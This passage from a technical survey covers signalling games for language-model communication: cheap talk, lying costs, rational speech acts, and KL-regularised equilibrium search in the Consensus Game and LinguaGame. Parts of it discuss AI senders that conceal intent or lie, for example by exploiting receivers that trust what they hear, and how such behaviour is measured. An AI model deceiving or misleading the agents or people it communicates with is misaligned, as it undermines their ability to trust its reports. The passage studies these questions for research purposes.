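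A penalty on longer phrases can also give a phrase a meaning that its words lack. "I got the car to start" describes the same event as "I started the car", but suggests there was some trouble. Jacob and colleagues model this with two phrases that could each describe either a normal start or a difficult one. Suppose that 80% of starts are normal, and that the sender loses 0.1 in utility for using the long phrase and nothing for using the short one. If the players use the short phrase for normal starts and the long one for difficult starts, the penalty applies 20% of the time and the sender's average utility is 0.98. If they do the reverse, the penalty applies 80% of the time and the sender's average utility is 0.92. The receiver's utility is 1 either way.

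Both conventions are equilibria, even though one is wasteful. Under the reversed convention, a sender whose car started normally could save 0.1 by using the short phrase, but the receiver would take it to mean trouble, and the sender would lose the reward of 1. So the 0.1 difference makes one convention better but doesn't ensure that the players adopt it.

De Jaegher and van Rooij examine what might lead people to an efficient or a wasteful signalling convention, using the example of a driver who can flash her headlights at oncoming traffic. Speed checks are rare, so the efficient convention is to flash only when there is one. They start from a situation in which nobody flashes and ask who would have a reason to begin. If the oncoming driver normally drives fast, only someone who has seen a speed check gains by flashing, so the efficient convention follows. But if fines are so high that the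 oncoming driver goes slowly by default, the only useful signal is that the road is clear, and drivers end up flashing most of the time, which is the wasteful convention. In an experiment they report, people settled on the efficient convention even in that situation, perhaps because its efficiency made it the obvious choice.

The basic form of the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of how people interpret language in which speaker and listener reason in turns about each other, also fails to predict the car example. *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* gets the prediction by adding uncertainty about what the words mean. The method of Jacob and colleagues gets it without this addition, once it has the costs and the prior. Using the short phrase for the common meaning lowers the sender's average cost more than using it for the rare one, so the method favours the short phrase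 for normal starts.

A researcher who adds a message cost is testing economy as well as clarity, and should report the two separately. A sender that averages 0.85 may have failed to convey its intent 15% of the time, or it may have succeeded every time and had 0.15 deducted for each message.

### A sender who wants the receiver to overshoot

In the games so far, the sender never gains from a wrong inference. Advisers often do. Suppose a roofer inspects a house and finds that a share $x$ of the roof needs replacing. The owner cannot climb up to check, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly that share. The roofer would like somewhat more work, $x+b$, but does not want to replace a whole roof over a few broken tiles, perhaps for fear of getting a bad name. If the owner replaces a share $a$, the utilities are

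$$U_R=-(a-x)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-x-b)^2$$

The message is cheap talk because it appears in neither utility formula. It affects the utilities only through what the owner does next, and the owner cannot verify it.

The roofer cannot credibly report the exact share. If the owner believed the figure, the roofer would add $b$ to the true share. If the owner subtracted $b$ from every figure, the roofer would add $2b$. Whatever amount the owner subtracts, the roofer has a reason to add $b$ more than that.

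A vaguer report can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium of such a game divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the fact lies in. The roofer might say only "minor damage" or "major damage".

The lengths of the intervals follow from two requirements. The first concerns the owner, whose best response to hearing an interval is its midpoint, since this minimises the average squared error. Call the intervals' lengths $\ell_1,\ell_2,\dots$, their midpoints $a_1,a_2,\dots$ and the boundary between intervals $j$ and $j+1$ $t_j$. The other requirement is that a roofer who finds damage of exactly $t_j$ must be indifferent between the two reports. If that roofer preferred the higher one, so would a roofer who had found slightly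 less damage, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. The boundary roofer's ideal is $t_j+b$, so this point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

$$(t_j+b)-a_j=a_{j+1}-(t_j+b)$$

The lower midpoint is half an interval below the boundary, at $t_j-\ell_j/2$, and the upper one is half an interval above it, at $t_j+\ell_{j+1}/2$. Substituting these gives

$$\frac{\ell_j}{2}+b=\frac{\ell_{j+1}}{2}-b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell_{j+1}=\ell_j+4b$$

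Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. The roofer's reports become vaguer as the damage gets worse, because the owner has reason to distrust claims of serious damage.

The growing lengths also limit how many intervals there can be. With $N$ of them, the lengths have to add up to 1:

$$N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)=1$$

The shortest interval must have a positive length, which requires $2bN(N-1)<1$. Two intervals are therefore possible only if $b<1/4$, three only if $b<1/12$, and four only if $b<1/24$. When $b$ is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

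When $b=0.12$, at most two intervals fit. The first has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$, and the second is $4\times0.12=0.48$ longer, at 0.74. The owner replaces 13% of the roof on hearing "minor damage" and 63% on hearing "major damage". A roofer who finds damage of exactly 0.26 would ideally replace 0.38 of the roof, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63.

The owner's average loss is the sum of $\ell_j^3/12$ over the intervals, because the fact falls in interval $j$ with probability $\ell_j$ and the average squared error there is $\ell_j^2/12$. For two intervals of 0.26 and 0.74, the loss is 0.035. An owner who learned nothing would replace half the roof and lose 0.083, and one who learned the exact share would lose 0. The table gives the most informative equilibrium at the four positive biases that *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) used to test language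 models as senders. The final row shows the point at which communication stops.

| Bias $b$ | Number of intervals | Longest interval | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.490 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.653 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus $b^2$, so vagueness hurts the roofer as much as the owner. At $b=0.12$ the roofer loses 0.050 in equilibrium and would lose only 0.014 if the owner always knew the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, draws the general conclusion that with these utilities both players prefer the more informative equilibria. Before going up the ladder, the roofer would gladly promise to be exact, but nothing enforces that promise once the roofer knows $x$.

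### Reading the cheap-talk benchmark

The most informative equilibrium is one of several, since babbling remains possible at every bias. Economists have a test that favours the informative one. An equilibrium fails the test if a sender with the lowest possible fact would gain by proving it. At $b=0.12$, a roofer who finds no damage would ideally replace 0.12 of the roof. Under babbling the owner replaces 0.5, so the roofer would do better by proving that the roof is sound and getting 0. With two intervals the owner replaces 0.13, almost exactly what this roofer wants, so the roofer has no reason to prove it. Wolitzky explains that in this version of the game only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test.

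This makes it a sensible benchmark, but only a sender that exceeds it is certain to be out of equilibrium. A sender that conveys less may be playing a less informative equilibrium of the game. Conveying more is called over-revelation, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues found it in all four language models they tested.

The benchmark also depends on $x$ being continuous. Wolitzky gives a version with only four possible facts, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender whose fact is 0 prefers an action of 3/16. Claiming 1/4 leads to an action 1/16 away from that, while telling the truth leads to one 3/16 away, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the bias were below 1/8, claiming the next fact up would overshoot the sender's preferred action by more than the truth falls short of it, so every sender would tell the truth. This matters for language-model games because their hidden information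 often comes from a short list, and when the options are far enough apart, a biased sender may be honest only because every available lie would move the action too far.

In all these versions the owner knows $b$, the roofer's wish for extra work, and knows that the message is meant as advice on repairs. The owner does not know the share of damaged roof and has to work out how far to trust the claim given the roofer's known motive. If the owner did not know whether the roofer was padding the bill, the bias would be unknown and the game would be different. A receiver could play the Crawford–Sobel game perfectly and still be unable to detect a private goal.

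More generally, Sobel names two conditions that are necessary for cheap talk to carry information. The players must have some common interest, and senders with different information must want different things from the receiver. Job applicants' cheap talk about their own ability fails the second condition, because applicants of every ability want the employer to think highly of them and would make the same claim.

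There is an exception when the sender knows about more than one thing. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and only cares whether the buyer buys one of them. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The buyer would learn nothing if the seller praised both products. But the seller can credibly say which one is better, because it doesn't care which one the buyer picks, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

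### When lying has a price

In cheap-talk games, lying does not directly reduce the sender's utility. At the opposite extreme, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two ends of a continuum and studies the cases in between, where the sender can lie but doing so directly reduces its utility.

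Suppose the roofer states a figure $m$ and dislikes stating a false one, with a cost of $k(m-x)^2$ on top of the usual loss. If the owner believes every figure, the roofer's best choice is to add $b/(1+k)$. With $b=0.12$ and $k=2$, that is 0.04 instead of the full 0.12. An owner who expects some exaggeration will subtract it, which leads the roofer to add more. But now the process settles down. When the owner subtracts $b/k$, here 0.06, the roofer's best choice is to add exactly 0.06, and the owner ends up with the true figure. (This holds away from the ends of the scale. Near the top, there is no room left to exaggerate.)

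If lying lowers the sender's utility, the sender may give precise but inflated reports instead of vague ones. An experienced owner can correct for the inflation, but an owner who takes the reports literally would replace too much of the roof every time.

A signal's cost can also make it credible when the cost does not depend directly on whether the signal is true. De Jaegher and van Rooij give the example of a man who lights a cigar with a $100 bill to show that he is rich. Onlookers believe him because a poor man would find this too expensive. Such a signal works only if it costs a pretender more than he would gain from being believed, and costs an honest sender less than he would gain. The cost can be the same for both if the honest sender has more to gain. Ordinary sentences rarely meet these conditions, since "I am quite certain" takes no more effort to write than "I am guessing".

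### When one player's gain is the other's loss

If the players' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium leaves both of them as well off as babbling would. The receiver can ignore the messages, so it does no worse than it would without them, and the sender can choose messages at random, so the receiver does no better. Crawford explains this intuitively by noting that a sender using cheap talk is in effect telling the receiver that it prefers the expected response to any other it could bring about. That gives the receiver a reason to respond as expected if the sender is a friend, but a reason to do something else if the sender is a pure opponent.

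Exact opposition requires more than ranking the outcomes in opposite orders. Wolitzky warns that players with opposite rankings may still care about the differences to different degrees, which can leave room for useful communication. But communication can fail even when interests are far from opposed. At $b=0.25$, the roofer and the owner still agree that a worse roof needs more work, but the owner can learn nothing in equilibrium.

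These results assume that both players reason their way to an equilibrium, which real opponents may not do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) uses the Allied landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies can announce an attack on Calais or Normandy and then attack either one, while the Germans choose which to defend. The announcement itself does not affect the payoffs. The hidden intent here is a plan of action, as it was in Cicero's messages. The Allies gain nothing by attacking a defended coast, 1 by attacking an undefended Normandy, and more, say 1.4, by attacking an undefended Calais. In equilibrium the Germans ignore the announcement, and the Allies attack Calais with probability 0.42 and gain 0.58 on average.

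The Allies could announce Normandy, attack Calais and gain 1.4 every time against a defender who believes announcements. Crawford therefore adds players who follow simple rules. Some senders always tell the truth and some always lie, while some receivers believe what they hear and others assume the opposite. Sophisticated players know how common each kind is. Under some plausible mixtures, the sophisticated sender announces Calais and attacks Normandy, as the Allies did. It gives up the larger payoff at Calais because a sophisticated defender will guard Calais, where a surprise attack would do the most damage.

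When payoffs are opposed, two players who understand each other's motives may thus say nothing, but one can lie successfully if the other is credulous. Language models trained to be helpful might well believe what other agents tell them. If so, a sender could gain by lying to them in a game where theory predicts that talk is useless.

### Matching the utility to the question

A shared reward is the right choice for a test of clarity because it gives the sender no incentive to hide its intent. It would be the wrong choice for modelling a lawyer with something to hide. Suppose the defence lawyer's question about clinic visits leaves the opponent with only a 0.3 probability of guessing the reason for it. A game that rewards both players when the opponent infers that reason would treat this as poor communication, even though the lawyer worded the question to conceal the reason.

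A test of honesty needs a sender that could gain by misleading the receiver. Under a shared reward the sender has no motive to lie, so its truthfulness is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could gain by lying. The Crawford–Sobel utilities provide that motive and a scale for its size, but they do not by themselves separate honesty from candour. An equilibrium sender at $b=0.12$ who says "at least a quarter of the roof is damaged" is truthful but vague. Measuring how much information reaches the receiver therefore tests candour, and a researcher who wants to study lying has to compare the stated figure with the fact.

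The sender's payoff is not a good measure of honesty either. With a trusting owner and a bias of 0.12, a roofer who reports the exact share loses 0.014 on average, and one who always adds 0.12 loses almost nothing. Both lose less than the 0.050 that the roofer loses in the most informative equilibrium. A researcher who knew only that a model had beaten the equilibrium payoff could not tell whether it had reported honestly or exaggerated.

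Whether the stated utility describes the sender's goals also depends on how the sender chooses its messages. In LinguaGame, a program computes policies that raise the utility, so the sender does choose by it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead state the payoff rule in the prompt and let the model decide what to write. If the model then reports the exact fact, it may have an aversion to lying that outweighs the stated payoff, as in the game with lying costs, or it may have failed to work out that exaggerating would raise its payoff. The stated utility describes the model's goals correctly only in the second case.

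Discretion is the hardest of the three to write down. It is tempting to pay the sender whenever the receiver fails to infer the secret, but a sender can earn that reward by mumbling. The utility needs one term for what the receiver should understand and another for what it should not:

$$U_S=P(\text{receiver understands the request})-\mu\,P(\text{receiver infers the reason})$$

The parameter $\mu$ is the weight that the lawyer's utility gives to keeping the reason for a question secret. Suppose the opponent understands "On which days did she attend the clinic?" with probability 0.95 and guesses the reason for it with probability 0.3. For "Was the clinic open on the date of this receipt?" the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. With $\mu=1$, the lawyer's utility is 0.65 for the first question and 0.05 for the second. A mumbled question for which both probabilities are 0.2 has utility 0, but it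 would have the highest utility of the three if only concealment counted.

Here a perfect score for concealment is the opponent's success rate without hearing any question, not zero. If the opponent would have suspected the receipt's date 20% of the time without hearing any question, an innocent question leaves that figure at 20%. If the opponent does much worse over many cases than it could have by ignoring the questions, the lawyer's wording is steering it towards wrong answers, and the game is measuring deception rather than concealment.

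## Computing sender and receiver policies together

The sender's and receiver's best policies depend on each other, so a program can't work out one and then the other. Instead, it starts with a guess at both and revises them until they stop changing or it runs out of rounds. The main methods are iterated best response, rational speech acts and regularised equilibrium search. They differ in how much each revision changes a policy and in whether they keep messages close to the ordinary meanings of the words.

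### Iterated best response

In iterated best response, the program holds the receiver fixed and gives the sender, for each intent, the message most likely to succeed. It also holds the sender fixed and gives the receiver, for each message, the best interpretation. Jacob and colleagues, in *Regularized Conventions*, write the two steps as

$$\pi_R^{(t+1)}(i\mid m)=\mathbf 1\big[i=\arg\max_{i'}\pi_S^{(t)}(m\mid i')\big],\qquad \pi_S^{(t+1)}(m\mid i)=\mathbf 1\big[m=\arg\max_{m'}\pi_R^{(t)}(i\mid m')\big]$$

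The superscript counts revisions. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\dots]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so each player makes one choice with certainty.

In the negotiation example, suppose stalling and settling are equally likely and the receiver starts by reading each message the natural way with probability 0.9. The players immediately adopt the natural code, in which a request for time always means stalling, and score 100%. A starting probability of 0.51 leads to the same code, but 0.49 leads just as surely to the reversed one, so two companies whose models differed by two percentage points could end up with opposite conventions.

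The order of revisions also matters. In the formulas above, both players revise at once. If the sender uses the natural code and the receiver the reversed one, each switches to the other's code, so they still don't match, and this can repeat forever. If they take turns, their codes match after one revision.

The receiver's step also leaves out the prior. When 90% of senders are stalling, the receiver's best guess is stalling even after an offer to sign, but the formula makes it guess that the sender wants to settle. The formula gives a best response only when the intents are equally likely or when the program first multiplies each probability by the intent's prior.

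### Rational speech acts

The rational speech acts framework replaces these all-or-nothing choices with graded ones. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, give its two steps:

$$\pi_S(m\mid i)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log \pi_R(i\mid m)-C(m)]\big),\qquad \pi_R(i\mid m)\propto \pi_S(m\mid i)\,p(i)$$

Here $C(m)$ is the cost of a message, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the sender favours the better messages. When $C(m)=0$ for every message and $\alpha=1$, the sender uses each message in proportion to the probability that the receiver would interpret it correctly. The receiver then applies Bayes' rule to the sender's new policy. The process usually begins with a literal receiver, who knows only which messages are true of which situations.

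Suppose a lawyer knows whether all or only some of the receipts are genuine, and can say either "some are genuine" or "all are genuine". The two cases are equally likely. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal receiver who hears it gives each a probability of 50%, while "all" is true only if every receipt is genuine.

If only some receipts are genuine, the lawyer has to say "some", since "all" would be false. If all are genuine, "some" would lead the literal receiver to the truth with probability 0.5 and "all" with probability 1. The lawyer therefore chooses between them at odds of one to two, saying "some" a third of the time. A receiver who knows this hears "some" with probability 1 in one case and 1/3 in the other, and so gives "some but not all" a probability of

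$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}=75\%$$

This is a graded version of the familiar inference that if all the receipts were genuine, the lawyer would probably have said so. A second round raises the figure to 83%, a third to 87.5% and a tenth to about 95%. Iterated best response reaches 100% in one round, and a high $\alpha$ comes close, with $\alpha=4$ giving 94% after one round.

The lawyer never says "all" falsely because the utility contains a logarithm. Franke, in *More on speaker utility*, explains that the literal listener gives an untrue reading zero probability, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the speaker never chooses an untrue message. This protection is weaker when the receiver's probabilities come from a language model, which typically gives even a bizarre reading some small probability. A false message then has a very low but finite utility, so the sender can still use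 it.

It is easy to assume that more rounds of reasoning always improve understanding. Jacob and colleagues describe the convergence of these methods as poorly understood, but Zaslavsky and colleagues had already proved what rational speech acts converges towards. Each step raises, or at least doesn't lower, the quantity

$$H_S+\alpha\,\mathbb E[V]$$

where $V$ is the bracket in the sender's formula and $H_S$, the entropy of the sender's policy, measures how much its messages vary for a given meaning. The value of this sum always settles at a local optimum. But the players can raise it by making the sender more random, even at some cost to understanding. The receiver's step never lowers the expected utility, while the sender's step can.

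Suppose the receiving negotiator starts by reading messages naturally with probability 0.9, so the odds of a natural reading are 9 to 1. When the two intents are equally likely and messages cost nothing, each round raises these odds to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the receiver stays at 90%. With $\alpha=1.2$, it reaches 93% after one round and more than 99% after five. With $\alpha=0.9$, it falls to 88% after one round and 68% after ten, and eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove more generally that the optimum is uninformative when $\alpha<1$ and a perfect code when $\alpha>1$, provided that meanings are equally likely, messages cost nothing, there are as many messages as meanings, and the starting point gives every reading a nonzero probability.

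People don't seem to reason to the limit either. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the method with an earlier online experiment in which participants received one word and picked the object it referred to. One object had a moustache, a second had glasses and a moustache, and a third had glasses and a hat. Someone who hears "glasses" can reason that "hat" would have been clearer for the third, and so pick the second. The method matched the participants' answers best after a single round with $\alpha=0.9$ (correlation 0.98), and running it to convergence made the fit worse. This is only one small task, but it gives a designer who wants people to understand the sentences some reason to stop early.

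### The Nairobi code

Iterated best response and rational speech acts use the ordinary meanings of words only as a starting point. Regularised equilibrium search includes those meanings in the utilities, so they affect every round. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows why this is needed.

Their game is a way of getting a language model's best guess at the answer to a question. Someone can ask the model for an answer, or show it an answer and ask whether it is correct, and the two methods often disagree. The researchers turn them into two players. A fair coin decides whether the sender should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The sender sees the result and picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates. The receiver sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the sender had. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it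 is wrong. (The hidden information is what the sender is trying to do, so this is a game about intent even though the question is about a fact.)

Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the candidates include Honolulu and Nairobi. The sender could answer "Nairobi" when it should be correct and "Honolulu" when it should be incorrect, while the receiver takes "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. The receiver would guess the sender's intent every time, and because the payoff depends only on whether the players agree, they would get a perfect score. Neither could gain by changing its policy alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though it labels the true answer incorrect.

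To favour the sensible code, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from its reference policy, which comes from the language model's own initial probabilities. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^0)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi^0(m)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the policy $\pi$ equals the reference policy $\pi^0$. It grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on choices that were unlikely under $\pi^0$, and it is infinite if $\pi$ uses a choice that had zero probability under $\pi^0$. Each player now maximises its expected payoff minus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the divergence.

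Suppose there are only two candidates, and in both roles the model starts with a probability of 0.8 on the sensible choice. Following the sensible code with certainty gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.8)=0.22$, and following the Nairobi code with certainty gives $\log(1/0.2)=1.61$. If $\lambda=0.1$, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.16, so both players are better off with the sensible code.

However, at $\lambda=0.1$, the two-candidate game still has an equilibrium in which each player follows the Nairobi code about 96% of the time, because a player who abandoned the code while the other kept following it would lose more payoff than it saved in penalty. This equilibrium disappears if $\lambda$ rises above about 0.11, or if the model's initial probability of the sensible choice is 0.9 instead of 0.8.

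In practice, the result depends partly on the starting policies. If both players initially favour Honolulu as the correct answer, each revision strengthens that preference, and the computation never comes near the Nairobi code. Likewise, a model that initially favoured Nairobi in both roles would end up favouring it more strongly. The penalty keeps the players' policies near the model's initial ones, which helps only if those are roughly right.

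### One update of the sender

If the receiver stays fixed, the sender's best policy under the penalty has a simple form. Let $Q(m)$ be the value of a message, meaning the payoff the sender expects from it. The sender chooses $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,Q(m)-\lambda\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi^0(m)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one message to another must gain nothing. The derivative, $Q(m)-\lambda\log\big(\pi(m)/\pi^0(m)\big)-\lambda$, must therefore be the same for every message, which gives

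$$\pi(m)\;\propto\;\pi^0(m)\,e^{Q(m)/\lambda}$$

The sender multiplies its initial probability for each message by a factor that grows with the message's value. As $\lambda$ increases, these factors go from very different to nearly equal.

In LinguaGame's illustration, the defence lawyer has three candidate utterances about the medical receipts, with initial probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the receiver would infer the true intent and the true strategy from each utterance with the probabilities in this table. LinguaGame weights these two probabilities equally, so an utterance's value is their average. The last three columns give the sender's updated probabilities.

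| Candidate | Initial probability | True intent | True strategy | Value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises no objection | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| Contests legal validity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.948 | 0.482 | 0.388 |
| Suggests theft | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.399 | 0.455 |

At $\lambda=0.1$, for example, the weight for contesting validity is $0.3\times e^{8.5}\approx 1{,}474$, compared with about 74 for suggesting theft and 7 for raising no objection. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the table.

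LinguaGame selects the utterance with the highest final probability, so what the lawyer says depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.69, the lawyer contests the validity of the receipts. Above that, the lawyer suggests theft, which the receiver is less likely to understand but to which the model initially gave a higher probability.

The same formula limits how far clarity can overcome the model's initial preference. LinguaGame's values lie between 0 and 1, so at $\lambda=0.1$ a difference in value can multiply the odds by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In the earlier example, the model initially favored a 60-token utterance over an 80-token one by a factor of 27,000, so the longer one would remain less likely even if the receiver always understood it and never understood the shorter one. A more realistic difference in value, such as 0.3, multiplies the odds by only 20, which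 offsets about six tokens of extra length. When candidates differ in length, the procedure may therefore often select for brevity.

The Consensus Game partly corrects for answer length by dividing each answer's probability under one instruction by the sum of its probabilities under both before rescaling. A long answer is improbable under either instruction, so much of the effect of length cancels.

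### Both players at once

In a real computation, the receiver's policy changes along with the sender's. If each player jumped straight to its best reply, the two could keep changing policies in response to each other, as the negotiators did. The piKL algorithm avoids this by having each player respond to the average of the other's past play and by keeping early policy changes small. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm for a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages. Programs that learned from human games played like people but weakly, while programs that searched for strong moves played in ways that people would not. Using the human-like policy as the reference produced a program that played both strongly and like a person. At $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted people's moves about as well as pure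 imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

In the notation used for the sender above, the update after round $t$ is

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(m)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{(t)}(m)+\lambda\log\pi^0(m)}{1/(\eta t)+\lambda}\right\}$$

where $Q^{(t)}(m)$ is the message's average value against the receiver's past policies. The receiver has a matching update for its interpretations. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how soon the players commit themselves. At first, $1/(\eta t)$ is large, the exponents are all close to 0, and the policy is close to uniform. As the rounds go by, $1/(\eta t)$ shrinks towards 0, and what remains is the formula for a single update.

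The computation is fast because it only reuses probabilities that the language model has already produced. The Consensus Game and LinguaGame both run it for 5,000 rounds. With four candidate answers, Jacob and colleagues measured about 40 microseconds per round in the Consensus Game, or about a fifth of a second in total.

*Regularized Conventions* applies the same algorithm to "some" and "all", and notes that the result closely resembles rational speech acts. When the meanings are equally likely and messages take no effort to send, the algorithm differs mainly in that each player responds to an average over all earlier rounds, and the reference policy counts in every round instead of only at the start. For the lawyer with the receipts, suppose the reference sender chooses evenly between "some" and "all" when both are true. At $\lambda=0.1$, the receiver ends up reading "some" as "not all"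 with a probability of 99%. At $\lambda=1$, the probability is only 57%, because the penalty holds both players close to the literal meanings. Extra rounds of rational speech acts keep strengthening this inference, whereas with this algorithm it settles at a level that depends on $\lambda$.

### What the guarantees cover

piKL comes with three guarantees, and each is narrower than it first appears. They concern regret, which is the difference between what a player earned over all the rounds and what it would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. A player's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

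The players' joint record of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, neither player would have done better by committing in advance to one policy. This condition is weaker than the equilibrium usually sought in signalling games. For example, ignoring the penalty, suppose two negotiators both use the natural code in odd rounds and the reversed code in even rounds. They succeed every time, so neither has any regret. But each player's average policy is a coin toss, so pairing those averages would succeed only half the time.

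The remaining guarantee limits how far a player's average policy can end up from its reference policy. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most about $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the payoffs. With payoffs of at most 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the limit is 10. The largest divergence possible in the lawyer's case is $\log(1/0.2)=1.61$, for a sender that always raises no objection, so the guarantee permits every policy the lawyer could adopt. It would exclude some policies only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.62. At $\lambda=0.1$, the update itself keeps the sender near its initial policy, but only loosely, as the table shows.

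For ordinary equilibria, the 2021 proof covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In LinguaGame and the Consensus Game, both players share the payoff. For games like these, Jacob and colleagues cite a later result that procedures similar to piKL converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game, given a small change to the penalty. They left the change out because their computations converged well without it. Even so, the equilibrium need not be the best one available, and the Nairobi code can be an equilibrium of the penalised game.

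### Two differences in LinguaGame's formulas

LinguaGame uses piKL, but the formulas in its January 2026 preprint differ from the original in two ways. One is in the denominator of the update. Ye and colleagues print $\eta+\lambda/t$ where the original has $1/(\eta t)+\lambda$. They set both parameters to 0.1, as the Consensus Game does, and with those settings the two expressions start far apart and end up almost equal:

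| Round $t$ | LinguaGame: $\eta+\lambda/t$ | Original: $1/(\eta t)+\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 10.100 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 1.100 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.200 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

For a sender facing a fixed receiver, only the final value matters, and the lawyer ends up contesting validity with either formula. But with the values in the lawyer's table, the original formula's first update gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.33, while LinguaGame's gives 0.05, 0.77 and 0.17. When both players are updating their policies, such a large early jump could commit them to a convention that a slower start would have avoided.

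Changing the settings would cause a bigger problem. In the original formula, the denominator approaches $\lambda$, so the learning rate $\eta$ affects how the players reach their final policies but not how strongly the penalty constrains those policies. In LinguaGame's version, the denominator approaches $\eta$. If $\lambda$ stayed at 0.1, the learning rate were raised to 1 and the receiver were fixed, the original formula would still give contesting validity a final probability of 0.95, while LinguaGame's would give it 0.43. The original guarantees do not carry over to LinguaGame's formula in general.

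The denominator may be a misprint. Ye and colleagues published the paper in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 and announced the release of their code, where readers can check what the program computes. What it computes matters much less for the results with both parameters at 0.1 than it would for any attempt to tune those parameters.

The other difference is that in LinguaGame, the receiver's value for an interpretation includes the prior probability of the intent as an extra factor. The sender's value for an utterance is just the weighted probability that the receiver infers the intent and strategy, as in the lawyer's table. Because of the prior, the receiver gains little from interpreting a rare intent correctly, while the penalty for moving stays the same.

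Suppose the receiver starts out undecided between two intents, and the sender always uses a message for one intent and never for the other. With the intent weight $w$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the final odds in favour of the correct reading are $e^{0.5p/0.1}=e^{5p}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the intent the message conveys. The receiver can therefore give the correct reading a probability of at most 99% if $p$ is 0.9 and 62% if $p$ is 0.1, however many rounds the program runs. A receiver using Bayes' rule would reach 100% in both cases, because only one intent produces the message.

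These figures are calculated from the printed formulas, not measured on the running system. They suggest that the two policies adjust to each other mainly when the intent is likely under the model. When the intent is unlikely, the receiver stays close to its first interpretation, and the sender does little more than pick the candidate it initially rated clearest, allowing for its own initial preferences.

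The earlier methods, the Consensus Game and *Regularized Conventions*, multiply both players' values by the prior. In the Consensus Game this is a factor of one half, because the two instructions are equally likely. If the lawyer's intent had a prior of 0.1, multiplying the sender's values by it would have the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, and the lawyer would suggest theft instead of contesting validity. So there is a good reason to leave the prior out of the sender's values, as Ye and colleagues do, whether or not they intended to.

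A more consistent repair would be for the program to divide the receiver's values by the overall probability of the utterance. The prior and the sender's policy would then combine into the probability that Bayes' rule gives for each intent, and the undecided receiver could reach 99% for a rare intent as well as a common one.

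## Testing whether a message conveyed the intent

A program that computes both the sender's and the receiver's policies also produces a score for them, but that score is a weak test. LinguaGame chooses an utterance partly because its own receiver would probably infer the intent from it, so any quirk of that receiver affects both the choice and the score. A fair test has to be independent of this computation. It should establish that the message varies with the intent, that the receiver responds to the message, and that the response is correct, because any of these can hold without the others.

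### Does the message vary with the intent?

The usual measure for the sender is mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the intent:

$$I(\text{intent};\text{message})=\sum_{i,m}p(i)\,\pi_S(m\mid i)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_S(m\mid i)}{p(m)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the overall probability of message $m$. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If each message has the same probability under every intent, the logarithms are all 0 and so is the mutual information.

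The negotiator in the earlier example, who is equally likely to be stalling or settling, asks for time with probability 0.9 when stalling and 0.2 when settling, or 55% of the time overall. The four combinations of intent and message contribute

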